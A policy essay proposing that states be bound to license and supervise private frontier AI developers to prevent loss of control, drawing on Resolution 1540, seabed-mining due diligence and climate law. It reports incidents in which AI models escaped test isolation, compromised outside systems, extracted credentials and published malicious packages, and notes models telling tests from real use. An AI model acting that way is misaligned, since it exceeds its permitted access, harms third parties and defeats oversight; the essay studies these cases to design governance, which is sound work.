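# Writing AI loss-of-control limits as duties on states to regulate private developers

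## The proposal and the background it needs

International limits on advanced AI could be written as a duty to regulate. Each state that joined would promise the others to pass and enforce domestic rules for private actors under its jurisdiction. It would have to license and supervise the private developers on its territory and stop them from crossing agreed limits, so that humans do not lose control of the systems those developers build. A private developer is a company or other non-governmental body that trains or runs frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) on its own account. The duty would not cover state programmes, meaning frontier AI work by a government, its armed forces or its intelligence services, or by others on their behalf. The approach follows UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which in 2004 obliged states to keep weapons of mass destruction away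 from non-state actors. Nobody appears to have published a full draft of such an instrument for AI, so the design has to be pieced together from closely related examples.

### Loss of control and the limits meant to prevent it

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and control is hard or impossible to regain. This definition closely follows the one in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to nominate. The report lists three conditions that would all have to be met. The system would need capabilities that let it undermine control, such as the ability to deceive its overseers, carry out long plans or copy itself to new hardware. It would also need a propensity to use them and a setting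 that lets it do so, for instance one that gives it access to cloud computing or permission to run code.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some of those cited by Bengio and colleagues think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that the necessary capabilities will never arrive, or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. A review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but supports continued monitoring.

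A treaty would have to settle on one definition of loss of control, and existing definitions differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That sets a low bar, because a failure lasting only a few days can meet it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes passive cases, in which people gradually hand over control without any system trying to take it. Licensing developers could do little about these cases, because users are the ones handing over control.

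A loss-of-control limit is a rule that restricts how developers build or run advanced AI in order to prevent loss of control. Three kinds are concrete enough to write into law.

The bluntest limit is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The cap forbids any training run above a set figure. An inspector can estimate a run's compute before it starts, from the chips and time the company plans to use, without having to predict what the finished model will be able to do. However, Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it compute for longer before it answers. A model under the cap could therefore end up more capable than one above it.

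Requiring a safety case would better separate dangerous training runs from safe ones. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will stay under control, and the rule would forbid a large run until a regulator had accepted one. OpenAI proposed something close to this on 30 November 2026. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to show sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, with a first threshold based on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The evidence is the weak point, because models can now quite often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

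The third kind is a restriction on AI that automates AI research. If models do most of the designing and training of their successors, capabilities could advance faster than people can check them. A rule might require human approval at fixed points or forbid unattended runs. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this in June 2026, when he called for mandatory testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder adds that he wants a government agency with the power to block or pull models that pose an unacceptable risk. That power makes the proposal a limit, because without it a developer could fail a test and carry on.

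Where to set any of these thresholds is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues write that it is still difficult to say at what point a model is likely enough to undermine control to justify mandatory measures, and they list this among the gaps in the evidence. The design examined here concerns whom a limit binds, not where it is set, so it would work the same way with a strict limit or a lax one.

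A loss-of-control limit differs from a misuse rule, which aims to stop people from using AI to do harm, for example to make a biological weapon. The limit restrains developers who may mean no harm, because the danger lies in the system's own behaviour. The two overlap when someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system or instructs it to evade oversight. Amodei treated them separately when he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he offered a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement every country could support. For loss of control, he asked for common testing standards, which are much weaker than a limit.

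### Three ways an international rule can reach a training run

Suppose states agree that no training run may exceed 10^27 operations (an illustrative number) unless a competent authority has accepted a safety case for it. A company in State A plans a run three times that size, and State B is worried about it. How the states wrote the rule determines what State B can demand and from whom.

States could write the limit as a restraint on their own conduct, the way arms control treaties restrain armies, or as a duty on each state to regulate companies. They could also bind companies directly, with an international body replacing the national regulator. Each form, used alone, leads to a different result when a training run goes ahead without a safety case.

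| Form of the rule | Who owes what to whom | The company trains without a safety case | State A's defence ministry does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds the state's own conduct | State A owes the other states its own restraint | No breach | State A is in breach |
| Duty to regulate | State A owes the other states a working law; the company owes obedience to State A | The company breaks State A's law; State A is in breach only if it had no such law or enforced it too weakly | No breach |
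| Binds companies directly | The company owes compliance to an international body | The company is in breach and answers to that body | No breach |

The middle row is the proposed design. Under it, State B has no claim against the company, and its claim against State A is mostly about effort, because duties of this type usually carry a standard of due diligence, which requires a state to make adequate efforts to prevent the harm but not to guarantee that it never happens. If State A had a decent licensing law and competent inspectors, and the company deceived them, State A may have broken no promise even though the dangerous model exists.

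Binding the company directly would close that gap, but international law seldom does it. The closest example is probably the European Union, whose AI Act applies to companies in every member state without first being written into national law. This works because the members had already built common institutions, including a court, while the United States and China share no comparable institutions.

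A state could sign up to both the first and second forms, and its defence ministry and its companies would then face the same limit. The state exemption, which leaves state programmes outside the duty, results from adopting the second form alone.

### Why private companies are the obvious target

Private companies build most frontier models, so a rule that applies to them covers most frontier development. The companies themselves wrote much of what governs them today. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management initiatives as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law.

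The case became much stronger in 2026. The containment failures that became public that year occurred during companies' own training and testing, and two of them prompted most of the political reaction.

The first involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on several models with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the isolation, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious internal activity until 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss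 of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack three days earlier. By 19 July it had also gone to the police, without knowing whose models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

OpenAI later traced the behaviour that led to the breach back to May, more than two months earlier, and attributed the breach to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as much as of security, CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company had also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two outside research organisations,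 METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. But OpenAI had commissioned it and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) noted, so it did not cover the weeks when the company overlooked the warning signs. A licensing authority would not have to accept a scope chosen by the company under review.

Anthropic's disclosure followed on 30 July. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the company to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. Three different models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database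 with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed anything.

Human error explains the Anthropic cases fairly well. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was used. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and says that the models did not subvert any safeguards. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, although it concedes that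 one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. Human error explains OpenAI's case less well, because the models there exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out.

The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of the strict definition of loss of control, under which nobody can regain control. It was over in about two and a half days, and its immediate consequences were limited. Under the looser European wording it arguably did count as loss of control, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has spoken of "significant loss of control events". The label makes little difference to the case for regulating companies. Licences and inspections exist to prevent ordinary industrial failures such as a misconfigured test range, and the limits are meant for cases where a model breaks out of a correctly configured one.

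The record consists of failures that companies chose to publish or that their victims noticed. A military or intelligence programme would very likely classify such a failure, so the absence of state programmes from the list is only weak evidence that they contain their models any better.

Most current proposals would regulate companies anyway. In September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called for mandatory pre-release testing and a legal bar on market entry for systems that fail, the Hindustan Times reports. That bar would not cover a model that an intelligence service builds for itself, because the model never enters a market. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that no government lets a company own a nuclear weapon, so none should leave a technology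 of comparable danger in corporate hands. He proposes global regulation together with government ownership, and floats the idea of the European Union buying Anthropic. If a state took over a developer as he suggests, a duty that covers only private developers would no longer apply to that developer's models.

The design raises the questions of whether it makes agreement easier and what it leaves out. The Indian Express reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. It also reported that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged the Security Council to concentrate on domestic capacity, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international work. A duty that leaves licensing to each government looks easier to agree to than an international inspectorate. But Trump has also argued that the United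 States needs no new AI-specific regulation, which the duty would require. A duty to regulate private developers also leaves out systems that governments build themselves, for example in a defence ministry, which would be no safer if nobody could control them.

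## How international law already makes states police private actors

International law mostly binds states, and it reaches private actors by making states responsible for controlling them. The Security Council did this in Resolution 1540 by listing controls that every state must have. Courts have done it more loosely through due diligence, under which each state chooses its own laws and courts judge whether it made a serious effort. A duty on states to regulate AI developers could borrow from both approaches, but the two treat a state's own activities very differently.

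### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004). It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it respond to a threat to peace with decisions that bind all UN members, so no state had to sign or ratify the resolution. The threat described in the UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) is that terrorists and traffickers might obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and drones to deliver them.

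Paragraph 1 forbids every state to support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use such weapons. This restrains the state's own conduct, so even the precedent for the AI proposal goes beyond a duty to regulate private actors. A government that secretly gives nerve agent to a militia breaches paragraph 1, whatever its criminal code contains.

Paragraph 2 of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires each state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must also prohibit attempting these acts, or helping or financing them. The ban applies "in particular", but not only, to terrorist purposes, so it also covers a smuggler who only wants money. An AI loss-of-control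 limit would also need to apply regardless of motive.

The Council left the details to national parliaments. Six days before the vote, France's ambassador said in an open debate that the Council would set the goals and each state would choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004).

Paragraph 3 works more like a licensing system. Hospitals, universities and farms use many of the materials that go into these weapons, so a flat ban would be absurd. States must instead:

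- account for the items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police their borders against smuggling and illicit brokering;
- control exports, transit and re-export, including the financing and shipping behind them, and check who the end user is.

The resolution is vague about what counts as "related materials". It defines them by reference to existing treaties, arrangements and national control lists, and paragraph 6 only encourages states to draw up such lists. South Africa's ambassador warned in the debate that without an agreed list, states would interpret the duty in conflicting ways. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, objected to the existing lists because closed groups of supplier countries had written them.

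Under paragraph 4, a committee of all fifteen Council members reports on how states are implementing the resolution. The Council "calls upon" states to send the committee a first report within six months. In UN practice, "calls upon" is weaker than "decides", the verb in the first three paragraphs, so it is doubtful that a state that never reports breaks a binding obligation.

Paragraph 5 protects three older treaties, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Nothing in the resolution may conflict with or alter the rights and duties of their members, or the responsibilities of the two inspection agencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The resolution depends heavily on these treaties and agencies, even though the paragraph looks like a technical savings clause.

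### Who counts as a non-state actor

The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when carrying out an activity that the resolution covers. The definition depends on authorisation rather than ownership or employment. A private company that builds missiles under a defence contract is acting under lawful authority, so the prohibition in paragraph 2 does not apply to it. A government scientist who sells weapon designs without authorisation is a non-state actor when he does so, even though the state employs him. In the debate, the US representative, James Cunningham, described non-state actors as those "not authorized by the State".

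The drafters had a real case in mind. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that supplied other states' nuclear programmes, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Khan claimed to have acted alone, which would make him a non-state actor despite his position in Pakistan's own programme. If officials had approved the sales, his network could have claimed state authority, and paragraph 2 might not have covered it. India's ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, seems to have been thinking of this when he told the Council that states could not escape accountability by blaming proliferation on private enterprise.

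The word "lawful" could limit that loophole, but the resolution does not specify whether it means lawful under national law alone or under international law too. If only national law counts, a government can take an activity out of paragraph 2 by authorising it. If international law also counts, a government that has renounced chemical weapons cannot lawfully authorise a contractor to make them, so the contractor remains a non-state actor. The second reading fits the resolution's purpose better, but no court or agency has the job of choosing between them, so each government can probably apply the reading it prefers.

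The words "any State" leave another gap in the definition, because a broker in one country who buys centrifuge parts for another country's weapons programme could say that the buyer had authorised him. The export controls in paragraph 3 should still cover him, since they apply whoever the customer is. The definition would be even harder to apply to AI companies, which sell the same models to ministries and to the public.

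### How far the resolution reaches state programmes

Resolution 1540 does not require any state to give up a weapon or stop building more, so the common description of it as leaving state weapons programmes alone is right as far as disarmament goes. South Africa complained that the draft covered non-state actors "while ignoring the threat to international peace and security posed by" proliferating states. Spain, one of the sponsors, conceded that the resolution would not make states that possess such weapons disarm any faster.

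Paragraph 3 makes the description less accurate, because its duty to account for and secure weapons and related materials contains no exception for those that governments hold. Only governments could lawfully hold nuclear weapons, so the duty would cover very little if it excluded state stockpiles. Pakistan appears to have understood the duty as including them. Its ambassador, Akram, told the Council about his country's command and control and the physical security of its "nuclear assets", and concluded that Pakistan could readily fulfil the first three paragraphs. One ambassador's remarks on a draft do not settle what the final text means.

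On this reading, the resolution requires a government to guard what it has, control what leaves the country and give nothing to terrorists, but does not cover what the government's own laboratories build. An AI instrument with the same wording could require a defence ministry to protect its models from theft without limiting what it trains.

The older treaties cover much of what the resolution leaves out.

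| Instrument | Limit on states' own weapons | Duty to police private actors | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Five states may keep nuclear weapons but must pursue disarmament talks; all other members renounce them | None spelled out | International inspectors check nuclear material in the states that renounced the weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Complete ban | Yes | No inspectorate |
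| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Complete ban, with destruction of stocks | Yes, including criminal laws | International inspectors visit government and industrial sites |
| Resolution 1540 (2004) | No support for non-state actors; weapons and materials kept secure | Yes, in detail | A committee reviews national reports |

The two conventions with complete bans already require each member to stop people on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the member itself to do. Akram cited this in arguing against the resolution, saying that the treaties already prescribed most of the necessary legislation and that negotiation among equals could fill any remaining gaps. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *1540er Issue #4* (2026), describes the resolution and the chemical weapons treaty as complementary. The treaty bans chemical weapons and verifies compliance, and the resolution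 adds national controls to keep the materials from non-state actors.

The resolution also bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the nuclear treaty, because the Council could impose duties on states without their signatures. New Zealand's ambassador welcomed this, saying that the draft would restrain states that had deliberately stayed outside the main treaties. But the resolution bound these countries only to its own limited duties, and they remained free to build nuclear weapons for themselves.

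The treaties have gaps. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003, and the biological weapons ban still has no inspectors. Akram reminded the Council that negotiators had worked for eight years on a verification protocol for biological weapons before it was rejected. But by the time the Council adopted Resolution 1540 on private actors, most states had already accepted some limit on their own weapons. Frontier AI has no comparable set of treaties, so an AI duty modelled on Resolution 1540 alone would lack the limits on states that the resolution supplements.

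### Who wrote it, and who objected

The proposal came from the United States in September 2003, when President George W. Bush asked the Council, in a speech to the General Assembly, to adopt a resolution against proliferation. By Akram's account, the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) then negotiated among themselves for five months. All five are nuclear-weapon states with a veto. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes how the text narrowed from a general counter-proliferation initiative to a code of conduct that the five could agree on. For example, China had a reference to interdiction (stopping suspect shipments) removed.

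Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland, none of them Council members, pressed for an open debate. On 22 April 2004 more than a quarter of the UN's 191 members asked to speak, and the chair limited each to four minutes.

Much of the criticism concerned the Council's right to impose a general and permanent rule on every state, when a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The Council had done this only once before on a comparable scale, when it ordered all members to act against terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Nambiar objected that the Council was assuming legislative powers that upset its balance with the General Assembly. Iran's representative, Danesh-Yazdi, argued in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Charter did not authorise the Council to act "as a global legislature". Algeria agreed that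 the Charter contained no such mandate but was willing to treat the resolution as an exception.

Akram made the complaint more pointedly, arguing that five states that kept nuclear weapons and could veto any decision were the wrong body to oversee everyone else's non-proliferation. The Philippines' ambassador noted that his country had nothing to proliferate but would carry the same obligations as countries that did. An AI duty that covered only companies would draw similar complaints if states with large government programmes wrote it.

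Supporters mostly replied that there was no time to negotiate a treaty. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but expected negotiations to take years, and the British representative argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. New Zealand supported the resolution as a "stopgap" and wanted work on a treaty to start urgently.

Pakistan feared that the resolution might later serve as a pretext for force, because Chapter VII of the Charter also lets the Council impose sanctions or authorise military action. Cunningham said that the resolution was "not about enforcement", and his British colleague added that any enforcement would require a new Council decision. These assurances helped to win acceptance, so the lack of penalties was part of the original bargain.

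The sponsors revised the draft three times, adding references to disarmament and extending the committee's initial term from six months to two years. Pakistan then voted in favour but repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" (UN Security Council record of the adoption). India, which had no vote, had put its reservations in writing the day before. In *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, Nambiar (2004) expressed general support for the resolution but said that, on matters for its Parliament, India would not accept externally prescribed standards that went against its constitution, interests or sovereignty.

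Taken literally, that reservation would let India decide which parts of a binding resolution it obeys. The resolution was worded loosely enough that the question of whether India could do this hardly arose. A stricter text, with fixed thresholds and a deadline for legislation, would have made that question unavoidable, and an AI limit with a set compute cap would be much closer to such a text.

### What states have done with it

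Formal participation is very high. The 1540 Committee told the Security Council in November 2025 that 185 member states had submitted reports, which were originally due in October 2004, and eight had not. According to UNODA, 157 states have named a national contact point, and the Stimson Center counted 47 that had submitted a voluntary action plan.

These numbers measure paperwork, so a state that reports having no export control law still counts among the 185. The committee's 2022 review found significant progress, but a United Nations statement on its results calls full implementation "a long-term task". Paragraph 3 has required effective export controls since 2004, yet according to UNODA only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, have enacted national export control legislation. Some of the other five may rely on customs law, but that is unlikely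 to cover everything paragraph 3 requires.

Limited capacity explains a good deal of this. At the committee's annual briefing in March 2026, several Council members pointed to uneven capacities and poor access to technical help, particularly in developing countries. The Stimson Center cites a 2020 survey that reached the contact points of 105 states. It drew 34 replies, and many respondents had trouble with reporting and were unclear about their role. The Council suggested a technical reference guide in 2011, and the committee published its first one, on export controls, more than 14 years later.

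The word "appropriate" also gives states leeway, because governments differ over what counts as an appropriate law. The Stimson Center finds that the committee's experts may not directly suggest how a particular state should implement the resolution. The requirements formally carry equal weight, so a country with a large chemical industry and a country with almost none receive the same list and little guidance on where to begin. This would probably matter less for AI at first, because frontier developers are concentrated in a few countries and weak regulation elsewhere would affect few training runs, but it would matter more if developers moved.

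The resolution provides for no sanctions, so weak compliance carries no automatic penalty. The committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unless it invites them. The committee must approve their proposals, and a single objection can block them. In March 2026 six of the nine expert posts were filled and the committee had no chair, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a bulletin on the Council's work. Russia wants the experts under strict direction, while the United States wants less committee oversight of them. In November 2025 the United States complained that one Council member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. A loss-of-control duty with the same kind of committee would depend on continued agreement among the states whose developers it was meant to restrain.

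The stopgap is still in place. In 2022 the Council unanimously renewed the committee's mandate for ten years, to 30 November 2032, with a further review due before December 2027 (United Nations, 2022). It is very hard to establish whether the resolution has made anyone safer, because no terrorist group had used a nuclear weapon before 2004 and none has since.

### Due diligence on the seabed

Resolution 1540 does not settle how hard a state has to try. The law of the sea is much clearer in its rules for companies that want to mine the deep seabed beyond any country's waters. A company may mine there only if a state sponsors it and it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which manages the area for all states. The sponsoring state has to ensure that the company follows the rules.

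Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, raised the question of what "ensure" means. It had sponsored a mining company and feared a liability it could never pay. On 6 May 2010 the Authority's council asked for legal advice, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and obligations of States sponsoring persons and entities*. The tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber answered on 1 February 2011. Its opinion was unanimous and was the Chamber's first decision, as the tribunal noted in *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011).

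The Chamber held that a sponsoring state has an obligation of conduct, meaning it must use adequate means and "do the utmost" to secure the sponsored company's compliance. Under an obligation of result, the state would be in breach whenever the company broke a rule.

A sponsoring state still cannot rely on a private contract with the company. It must adopt reasonably appropriate laws, regulations and administrative measures, then monitor and enforce them. Riskier activities require more care, and measures that were diligent one year may fall short later as scientific knowledge improves. Such a standard would suit AI better than a fixed list of safeguards, because the evidence about what keeps a model under control changes within months. But a regulator could not know in advance whether it had done enough.

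Poisel (2012), in *Deep Seabed Mining*, observes that the Chamber's opinion sets the highest standards of due diligence for every sponsoring state, developed or developing. The Chamber was concerned that companies would otherwise register in countries with lax rules, much as shipowners choose flags of convenience. Some of a sponsoring state's direct obligations, including precaution, can still vary with its capabilities.

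A sponsoring state is liable only if it failed to meet its own responsibilities and that failure caused damage. If a miner wrecks a stretch of seabed and goes bankrupt, but its sponsor had good laws and inspected regularly, the damage may go uncompensated. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover such damage. The gap could be far larger with AI, because no fund could compensate for a permanent loss of control.

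The seabed rules are stronger than the AI design in two respects. A miner answers to an international body as well as to its sponsoring state, which provides a second safeguard if the national regulator is weak. The duty to ensure compliance also covers mining by states themselves and by state enterprises.

Elsewhere, the same convention exempts warships and other government vessels on non-commercial service from its rules on protecting the marine environment. But each state must adopt measures to make those vessels act consistently with the rules, so far as is reasonable and practicable. This obligation is weak, and the navy itself is likely to judge what is practicable, but it does give states some duty over their own vessels.

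### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Sponsorship creates a special relationship between a state and a company. The International Court of Justice addressed a more general case in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The UN General Assembly had asked what international law requires states to do to protect the climate, and what follows if they fail. Private companies and households produce much of the world's greenhouse gas, so the Court had to explain how a state could be in breach because of emissions it did not itself cause.

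The Court answered that a state can breach its obligations by failing to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. It also mentioned fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences as possible grounds for a breach. The private emissions do not become acts of the state, because the wrongful act is the government's own omission, as it would be for State A in the earlier example if it had no licensing law.

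The Court called this a duty of conduct with a stringent standard of due diligence, because the threat to the climate is so serious. What a particular state must do depends partly on its capabilities, the available science and the relevant international rules. The Court also read the Paris Agreement as combining two kinds of duty. Preparing and submitting a national climate plan is an obligation of result, since a state has either done it or not. Carrying out measures to achieve the plan's aims is an obligation of conduct. Resolution 1540 can be read in the same way, because it is easy to check whether a state has a law but states can argue about how well they enforce it.

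Advisory opinions do not bind states as a judgment would. This one carries weight because the Court was unanimous and relied partly on customary law, which arises from the consistent practice of states that believe they are legally bound. Customary law applies even to states that never joined the climate treaties or have withdrawn from them. A claimant seeking compensation must still show a sufficiently direct causal link between a government's failure and the claimant's losses, which is hard when every country emits greenhouse gases.

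The customary duty to prevent harm across borders began with a case about a private smelter in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farmland in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage and ordered controls on the plant. The International Court of Justice applied a related principle in the Corfu Channel case in 1949, after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning.

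This duty covers states' own conduct as well as private conduct. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice affirmed that states must ensure that activities within their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, it described due diligence as including control over "public and private operators". Probably the clearest example is a road that Costa Rica's government built along its border river with Nicaragua. In 2015 the Court found that Costa Rica had broken international law by not assessing the road's environmental impact first, even though Nicaragua had failed to prove significant harm.

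Resolution 1540 and customary law therefore differ on the state exemption. The resolution focuses on people who lack state authority. Under the customary duty, a government that conducts a dangerous activity itself owes at least as much care as one that merely permits it. A treaty on private AI developers would not end that duty unless its members agreed to end it, and a clause preserving other obligations, like the resolution's paragraph 5, would be sensible.

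It is uncertain how much that would achieve for AI. Most of the case law concerns physical damage to land, water and air, and states disagree about whether a binding duty of due diligence exists in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands have said that it does, while the United Kingdom and Israel have said that state practice does not yet support one. Breaches would also be hard to prove. Even Hugging Face did not know at first whose models had attacked it. If a defence ministry's model broke into a hospital's systems abroad, the ministry could not argue that the customary duty covers only companies, but it could argue that the duty does not extend to software or that it had taken adequate care. Any records showing that it had not taken adequate care would probably be classified.

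## What a duty to license private AI developers would contain

An AI duty would have to let states permit private development under conditions, because that development is lawful and the governments that host it want most of it to continue. Resolution 1540's central prohibition works because no government argues that armed groups should have chemical weapons. Given this difference, states could not adapt the resolution just by replacing weapons with frontier AI.

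The resolution's definition of a non-state actor would then defeat the duty. The definition covers only people and bodies that act without a state's lawful authority, and a licence is a form of lawful authority, so a company could argue that it stopped being a non-state actor once it was licensed. An AI text would have to define a private developer by who runs the project and on whose behalf, whether or not a government has approved it.

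A prohibition also does not need a numerical limit, because the permitted amount is zero. A licence always permits some risk, and a phrase like "appropriate effective laws" would let each government decide how much.

### Model clauses

The wording below is an illustration. Nobody has proposed it in this form, though most of its parts have a source. It uses the threshold from the State A example.

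1. **Trigger.** Each state shall forbid private developers under its jurisdiction to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, or to continue developing a model that shows a listed dangerous capability, unless they hold a licence.
2. **Licence.** The national authority shall grant a licence only after it has accepted a safety case showing that the risk of loss of control stays below a common ceiling. The licence shall cover training, internal use and release.
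3. **Halt.** The authority shall have the power to stop a training run, or the use of a model, within 24 hours. An appeal shall not delay the order.
4. **Incidents.** Developers shall monitor their models and report any escape from a test environment, or any attempt to evade oversight, within 72 hours. The state shall inform the other parties within seven days.
5. **Computing power.** Each state shall forbid data centres to supply an unlicensed run. It shall also forbid the export of listed chips, and of the weights of licensed models (the numbers that make up a trained model), to states without an equivalent law.
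6. **Reports.** Each state shall report every licence that it grants, refuses or suspends to an international secretariat, with the size of the run and the reasons.

Compute is a practical trigger for licensing because the authority can check it in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, which is too late if the model is dangerous. The capability test in clause 1 is meant to catch efficient models that stay under the compute threshold.

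Proposed thresholds differ by a factor of at least ten. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gave 10^24 operations as an example. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes 10^25, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test exempts small firms, but it fits a loss-of-control limit less well, because a model that escapes is no less dangerous when its developer has little money.

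Belfield and Anthropic also disagree about which way the threshold should move. Belfield expects it to rise, so that it still covers only the few largest systems. Anthropic notes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests adding a capability threshold over time. Anthropic's reasoning seems better suited to loss of control. If training became ten times more efficient, a company could use 10^26 operations to train a model that takes 10^27 today, and it would need no licence.

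Trager and colleagues sketch separate licences for each frontier model, the firm and the data centre. The firm's licence would depend partly on its security and its compliance record. Belfield describes a gradual version. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a safety case, and eventually need approval in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Regulators could then decide separately whether to allow the model's release.

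A licence would need checkpoints during training and an expiry date, because one decision before training would not be enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that one-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements. The licence would also have to cover internal use, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests.

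Some governments might prefer to delegate the assessment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to oversee developers. Developers that complied would get a legal safe harbour, which the private body could revoke if they stopped complying. This scheme would not satisfy clause 2, because a developer that lost its safe harbour could accept the extra legal risk and keep training.

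Current proposals are weakest on the power to halt. Anthropic lists possible remedies that include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects a violation, and restrictions on models already in use. It also suggests limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court, with provisional measures if a catastrophe is imminent. These remedies all concern deployment, so an agency with these powers could not stop a training run. Switching off a finished model looks technically easier. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates twenty tools for governing models in use and counts an off-switch among seven that a domestic regulator could mandate directly and that vendors already offer in some form. The regulator would have no authority outside its territory, which is the reason for an international duty.

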